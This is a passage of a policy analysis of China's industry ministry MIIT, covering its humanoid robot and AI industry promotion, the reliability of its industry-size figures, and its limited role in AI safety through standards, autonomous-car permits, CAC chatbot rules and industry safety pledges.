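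The 2027 goal of an industry big enough to drive economic growth is much further off. UBTECH, another large maker, sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, and its factory robots were still working on trial production lines. Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, argued that the next test was whether the robots could work reliably and cheaply enough to justify making so many. Unitree listed in Shanghai on 19 August 2026. Nine days later, even after its shares had fallen sharply, investors valued it at about 140 times its 2025 revenue. Kynge (2026), in *Is China's humanoid robot industry a bubble?*, wrote that the listing had increased fears that the government's ambitions exceeded demand. Ding (2026), in *China's Overhyped Embodied AI Sector*, criticized the hype more harshly, and has long argued that China is slow to spread AI through its economy.

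Local copying may have made this worse. In August 2026 the planning commission warned against "blind imitation" and a herd-like rush into robotics, according to Global Times' *China requires robotics industry development to suit local conditions* (2026). MIIT had also advised local governments in 2023 to act according to their own conditions, but local leaders have good reason to want any industry the ministry names as the next major one.

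### DeepSeek and open-source models

Jin had already stopped appearing in public when DeepSeek released R1. He has made no known statement about the company, and he should get neither credit nor blame for how the ministry responded to DeepSeek's success.

His ministry favoured open-source software, which anyone can use and modify. Its predecessors had also called for open-source AI platforms in 2017. The humanoid and future industries documents both included promises to build open-source communities. But these general policies on software and developers don't show that MIIT foresaw the success of free Chinese language models.

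After Jin left, the ministry began promoting such models internationally. At WAIC in July 2026, vice minister Ke Jixin promised that China would offer high-performance open-source models to other countries, according to China Daily's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026). That month MIIT put total downloads of open-source large models at more than 10 billion, according to Global Times' *China has over 400 humanoid robot models, surpassing half of global supply* (2026). Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one developer can download the same model many times.

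### AI in factories after Jin

AI Plus, the policy closest to Jin's speeches, continued under his successor. It entered the government's annual work report in March 2024, the same month Jin announced an AI plus initiative for industry. In 2025 the government published guidelines to spread AI through the economy and society, a much wider programme that included what Jin had presented mainly as a policy for industry.

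Factories began to use more AI. The share of large-model use cases in production and manufacturing rose from 19.9% in 2024 to 25.9% in 2025, according to CAICT figures in *People's Daily*. By mid-2026, MIIT said that more than 30% of larger companies used AI. It is unclear how much use a company needed to qualify, so the figure may count a factory whose office staff use a chatbot the same as one that runs its production line with AI.

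In a 2026 speech that would have suited Jin, Ke called for closer integration of AI with industry and for robots to meet real needs on a larger scale.

### How large the industry is

Officials often cite the growth of the "core AI industry" as proof that policy is working. The figures come from MIIT's leaders and from CAICT, so the ministry that promotes the industry is also the main source on its size.

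| Figure given in | Companies | Size of the core industry | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | More than 3,000 | More than 400 billion yuan | Jin and his predecessor |
| July 2023 | More than 4,300 | 500 billion yuan | Vice minister Xu Xiaolan |
| June 2024 | More than 4,500 | More than 578 billion yuan for 2023, up 13.9% | Vice minister Shan Zhongde for companies; "official data" for size |
| Late 2025 | More than 5,300 | More than 900 billion yuan for 2024, up 24% | CAICT |
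| December 2025 | Not given | More than 1.2 trillion yuan expected for 2025 | CAICT |

The rows in the table don't form one series, although they look like steady growth. The 2023 figure comes from Xinhua's *China home to over 4,500 AI companies* (2024), and the 2024 figure from Xinhua's *China's AI industry thrives with over 5,300 enterprises* (2025). Growth of 24% from 578 billion yuan in 2023 would give about 717 billion in 2024, not 900 billion. CAICT must have started from a 2023 base of roughly 726 billion, so someone either revised the earlier figure or counted more businesses as AI.

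Local governments use other definitions. Shanghai counts only companies with yearly sales of at least 20 million yuan, yet still reported 118 billion yuan for the first quarter of 2025. At that rate, the city alone would produce more than half of CAICT's national total for 2024, so Shanghai probably counts more of each company's business as AI. By CAICT's estimate, China passed the State Council's 2030 goal of 1 trillion yuan about five years early, but that depends on whether the definition has stayed the same since 2017.

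Even a consistent series would not show how much of the growth the ministry caused, because ChatGPT set off a worldwide rush into AI in the same years, and private investors, local governments and companies such as Fourier had started on humanoids before MIIT published its opinions. More modest results can be traced to the plans, such as the 2025 call on computing technology, which carried out a specific promise from 2023. A fair test of the subsidies would compare companies that won a call with similar companies that narrowly lost, but no such comparison is known.

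The plans probably had their most direct effect on infrastructure. According to CAICT, infrastructure revenue grew 54% in 2024, compared with 18% for models and 13% for applications. Computing centres are also where the plans set numerical targets and cities offered subsidies. But when a city buys equipment for a new centre, the industry's revenue rises even if the centre then stands half empty.

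## What the ministry did about AI safety

MIIT had far more control over some AI safety measures than others. It could write standards for its own industries and decide which cars went on sale. It was a junior partner to the CAC on rules for algorithms and chatbots. Its only link to the safety pledge that Chinese AI companies signed in December 2024 was through CAICT.

### The 2024 guidelines on AI standards

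In June 2024, while Jin was in charge, MIIT and three other bodies issued guidelines on which AI standards China should write. The others were the CAC's office, the planning commission and the national standards agency. An English translation is available as CSET's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2025). The stated goal is to seize the AI industry's opportunities for development, and the standards fall into seven parts:

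1. Basics, such as terminology and testing
2. Supporting technology, such as data, chips and computing centres
3. Key technologies, such as large models and AI agents
4. Products and services, such as robots and cars
5. AI in manufacturing
6. AI in other fields, such as farming and healthcare
7. Safety and governance

The safety standards in the seventh part are meant to apply throughout the life of an AI system. They cover data, algorithms, models, networks, safety testing and labels on AI-generated content. The governance standards cover reliability, fairness, explainability, ethics reviews, robustness (whether a system keeps working when conditions change) and whether people can trace what a system did.

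Most of this concerns how AI behaves, although *anquan* in the Chinese text from 工业和信息化部 (MIIT) also covers ordinary cybersecurity. According to the introduction, standards are also meant to protect "industrial security", which is closer in meaning to independence from foreign suppliers.

The guidelines do not mention loss of control over AI or models that could help someone build a weapon. They include plans for standards on autonomous agents, but list these under key technologies, as a function to develop. Standards for testing models could later cover severe risks, but the guidelines do not require this.

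Dong Jian of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which belongs to MIIT, told the state broadcaster that safety standards would draw technical "red lines" (CCTV's *人工智能产业新标准发布!专家解读* (2024)). That is a strong term for standards that are mostly voluntary. Chinese companies must follow only the standards the state declares mandatory, and the guidelines do not specify which AI safety standards, if any, would be mandatory.

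### Whether China met the targets

The guidelines set three targets for 2026, but the public figures are hard to compare with them. In August 2026, Vice Minister Xin Guobin said that China had written nearly 200 key AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). That figure is a running total and may include standards older than the guidelines.

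The market regulator, which oversees national standards, said in November that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards (Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026)). The Chinese report by 王 (2026), *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准*, adds that the regulator worked with MIIT and other ministries. Neither report gives a starting date or the number of standards finished.

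| Target for 2026 | Latest figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 new national and industry standards | Nearly 200 in total, old and new | Probably met |
| More than 1,000 companies applying and promoting the standards | No known count | Unknown |
| A part in writing at least 20 international standards | 78 led by China, some perhaps unfinished | Very probably met |

The first target was modest compared with the ministry's plan for 2025, *2025年工业和信息化标准工作要点*, which called for more than 1,800 industry standards across all its sectors in that year alone.

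None of these figures shows how many standards are about safety. The 78 include work on "security and trustworthiness" but also on smart cities and factories. The regulator singled out one safety project, an international guideline on risks from generative AI such as deepfakes and model "poisoning" (corrupting a model, for example through its training data). These dangers are real but not catastrophic.

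### The ministry's own standards committee

In July 2024 MIIT published a plan for its own AI standardization committee. The committee began work around the end of the year, after Jin had stopped appearing in public, so he can get some credit for the plan but little for the committee's work.

The ministry's AI standards committee grew quickly. By December 2025 it had more than 800 member organisations and eight working groups, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The working groups had approved 88 standards, and 52 were waiting for the ministry's approval. SESEC also expected some competition with an older national committee on AI, which had already produced more than 80 standards.

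TC260, a national cybersecurity committee, has the lead on safety rather than either of these committees, according to the World Internet Conference's 2025 report on AI standards around the world, *全球人工智能标准发展报告*. In July 2025, after Jin left, MIIT's committee published a guide to safety standards for the ministry's own industries.

According to the same report, safety and governance standards are progressing more slowly worldwide than those for technical performance. Its lead author, Wei Kai, had little reason to exaggerate the problem, since he is also secretary-general of MIIT's committee and runs CAICT's AI institute.

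In 2026 the national authorities issued eight guidance documents on how AI agents should identify themselves, find each other and use software tools. 马 (2026) reported in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* that the China Electronics Standardization Institute led the work with companies such as Huawei. The documents are mainly meant to help agents from different companies work together, but an identity code could also help investigators find out which agent caused an accident.

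### Data security

The ministry's data security measures of December 2022 are older and stricter than the AI guidelines. They took effect in January 2023 and apply to companies in industry and telecoms. Companies must classify their data as general, important or core. Those with important or core data must register it with the authorities and assess the risks at least once a year. They also need the ministry's approval before giving data stored in China to foreign regulators of industry or telecoms.

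These measures protect the data that factories might use to train or run AI. Jin described the risk to such data more clearly than any other danger in his February 2024 article. The measures serve both meanings of "safe and controllable" to some extent, because they protect against theft and tampering as well as foreign access. But they are not specific to AI, and protecting data does not prevent a company from training a model that behaves badly.

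### Cars

MIIT's power is easiest to see in cars, because of its control over new models.

On 17 November 2023 MIIT and the ministries for police, housing and transport announced a pilot for L3 and L4 vehicles. An L3 car drives itself under set conditions but may ask a person to take over, while an L4 car does not need a person on call. Companies had been testing such cars on public roads for years with local permits. The pilot offered a way to get national approval for a model, in several steps:

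1. A carmaker applies together with an operator that will run the vehicles and a city that will host them.
2. The ministries choose which groups may take part.
3. The carmaker tests the vehicle and submits it for a safety assessment.
4. If it passes, MIIT can approve the model with restrictions, such as a speed limit or a list of permitted roads.
5. The operator registers and insures the vehicles, then runs them in the approved area.

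The carmaker also has to show that it can handle cybersecurity, data protection and software updates. It must monitor the vehicles on the road and report accidents, and the authorities can suspend a pilot if they find a serious danger.

In June 2024 the ministries chose nine groups, led by companies such as BYD and NIO. MIIT approved the first two L3 models only in December 2025, eight months after Jin lost his last post. Changan's model could drive itself in traffic jams in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h, and the model from BAIC's Arcfox brand could drive itself on certain roads in Beijing at up to 80 km/h. Two years is a long time in the Chinese car industry, so quick approval was clearly not the ministry's first priority.

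### After the crash of March 2025

On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 hit a barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three students. The car's driver assistance had been on until seconds before the crash. The system was not L3 and the driver was still responsible, so the pilot's rules did not apply. The accident raised the question of whether carmakers had led drivers to trust such systems too much.

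On 16 April MIIT called in the carmakers. It told them to stop exaggerating what their systems could do, not to use customers as testers, and to test software updates fully before sending them to cars. Jin was still formally the minister, but Li Lecheng was running the ministry.

On 28 February, a month before the crash, MIIT and the market regulator had already published a notice that restricted exaggerated marketing and tightened control of software updates. Li replaced Jin as Party secretary that day, so officials must have drafted the notice while Jin was nominally in charge. His part in it is unknown, since he had been out of sight for about two months.

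In July 2026 the ministry continued to press carmakers on safety, telling them to look for safety problems in their vehicles and suppliers, assess their driver assistance and self-driving systems more carefully, and avoid false advertising, according to a newspaper of the National Bureau of Statistics (2026). It also told them to stop competing irrationally. This is an economic concern, but it also affects safety because a price war gives companies a reason to cut back on testing.

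A few weeks later China published GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory safety standard for L3 and L4 autonomous-driving systems, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026). Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that it takes effect on 1 July 2027 and applies to both passenger and goods vehicles. Most of the standards in the 2024 guidelines, by contrast, are not mandatory.

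Here "safe and controllable" refers to how the AI behaves. The rules deal with accidents that can kill a few people at a time and do not cover large models outside cars. Still, they are good evidence that MIIT could slow down a promising technology for the sake of safety. No comparable MIIT permit is known for a large model that helps run a factory.

### Rules led by the CAC

The most important Chinese rules on chatbots and online algorithms come from the CAC. MIIT signed all four of the main ones:

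| Rules | In force | Who led MIIT when they were issued | Main requirements | MIIT's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommendation | March 2022 | Xiao Yaqing | Let users turn off personalised recommendations; register algorithms that can sway public opinion | Supervise as the telecoms regulator |
| Deep synthesis | January 2023 | Jin | Label deepfakes and similar content; check users' identities | Supervise as the telecoms regulator |
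| Generative AI | August 2023 | Jin | Use lawful training data; pass a security assessment and register influential public services | Supervise within its field |
| Labelling of AI content | September 2025 | Li, with Jin still minister in title | Add visible labels and hidden ones in the file's data | Deal with violations as the telecoms regulator |

In each case the CAC coordinates and the other agencies act "according to their responsibilities". MIIT's practical role comes from its existing work on telecoms licences and apps. Under the labelling rules, for instance, app stores must ask developers whether their apps generate content with AI. None of the rules gives MIIT a separate programme for testing models.

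A mandatory technical standard supports the 2025 labelling measures. The CAC published a draft in September 2024, when Jin was still active, but there is no sign that he influenced it.

These rules are mainly about content and consumers. The generative AI measures require services to uphold "core socialist values", so "controllable" can also mean politically controllable. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS lists political control among the word's meanings. The measures also encourage domestic development of AI chips and software, which supports independence from foreign suppliers.

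The CAC enforces its rules on a large scale. In the first stage of a 2026 campaign, it took action against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information (植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's newsletter). The rules have some safety benefits. Labels help people recognise deepfakes, and an assessment before launch gives the state a chance to stop a service.

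The generative AI measures do not apply to models that companies develop but do not offer to the public in China, so they would not cover a dangerous model that a company kept for its own use. An assessment of a public chatbot could check whether it helps with weapons or cyberattacks, but the measures focus far more on illegal content, discrimination and privacy.

### The AI law that has not arrived

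A general AI law could close some of these gaps. The State Council included a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, while Jin was minister, but no bill reached the legislature in those years.

The legislature's 2026 plan (*全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划*) lists "the healthy development of AI" only among topics for research and drafting. The same list includes a telecoms law, which is clearly in MIIT's field. Revisions to the road traffic law, which matter for self-driving cars, are further along, with a first review due this year.

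The government has since sounded more eager to legislate. In May 2026 the State Council called for faster work on comprehensive AI legislation in its 2026 agenda, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the planning commission, promised faster work on the legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. China still had no national AI law when Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported her remarks.

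Little is known about MIIT's part in the planned legislation. The planning commission and the justice minister have made most of the public statements about it. MIIT must have a strong interest in the bill, since it covers computing power and major uses of AI, but no known document gives the ministry the lead or records Jin's opinion of the bill.

### The companies' safety commitments

On 24 December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) announced a set of safety commitments. Seventeen Chinese companies signed, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and Zhipu. They promised to:

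- set up teams to manage AI risks
- test their models for safety, including by having testers attack them
- protect data and computing infrastructure
- be open about their safety measures and their models' limits
- support research on the safety of advanced AI

The AIIA is closely tied to CAICT, so the pledge came from an organization close to the ministry, but it was not an MIIT rule. Jin had stopped appearing in public by then, and he has made no known comment on the pledge.

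These promises come closer to addressing severe risks than anything else connected to MIIT from the period. They apply to developers of large models and concern how the models behave. However, they leave out a central part of the commitments that Zhipu and other AI companies had made in Seoul that May. Those companies promised to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or release the model if they could not keep its risks below that point. At WAIC in July 2025, the organisers presented an expanded version of the Chinese pledge that added frontier risks and international cooperation.

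There is little evidence that the signatories have complied with the pledge. No independent audit of them is known, and breaking the pledge carries no legal penalty. DeepSeek published safety tests of R1 with the version of its paper that appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. This fits the promises on testing and openness, but the journal's reviewers may have prompted it more than the pledge did.

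CAICT also tests models itself. According to Concordia AI (2024), a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, Wei Kai presented CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark at a forum during WAIC 2024. He said it checks "red lines" in AI development and use, with a particular focus on social ethics, and argued that outside testers could lower the cost of safety for companies. However, CAICT is not very independent, since it belongs to the ministry that promotes the industry.

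### Content control, industry growth or safety?

Critics can fairly say that most of this system serves purposes other than safety. The stated goal of the standards guidelines is industrial opportunity, and much of the CAC's rules concerns what chatbots may say. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group wrote in the DigiChina forum that China emphasizes the safety of applications and imposes only "modest requirements" on the underlying models. She argued that when Chinese models were behind, officials treated their safety as a distant concern. This fits Jin's tenure, when no known MIIT rule required developers to check large models for dangerous abilities before releasing them.

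Defenders of the Chinese approach think it makes sense to deal with present harms first. At Concordia AI's forum, the law professor Zhang Linghan said China should distinguish immediate risks from uncertain future ones. She called the country a "leading follower" in AI whose rules had to support development while making clear who was legally responsible for harm. Car permits are the best example in her favour, because they deal with a danger that already exists and MIIT can withhold them.

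Her argument is weaker for advanced models, because a company that waits for proof of a severe risk may get that proof too late. The experts at the same forum, including Wei, agreed that existing safety tests were inadequate. CAICT, the institute most involved in this work, still said in January 2026 that ways of defending AI systems were at an exploratory stage and that traditional management did not fit them well (*人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026)).

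After Xi's speech at WAIC in July 2026, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected stricter rules, with more testing before release and tighter limits on what Chinese companies could publish. Lu thought China's leaders had more reason to take model safety seriously now that Chinese models were approaching the frontier. Most of that change came after Jin left office.
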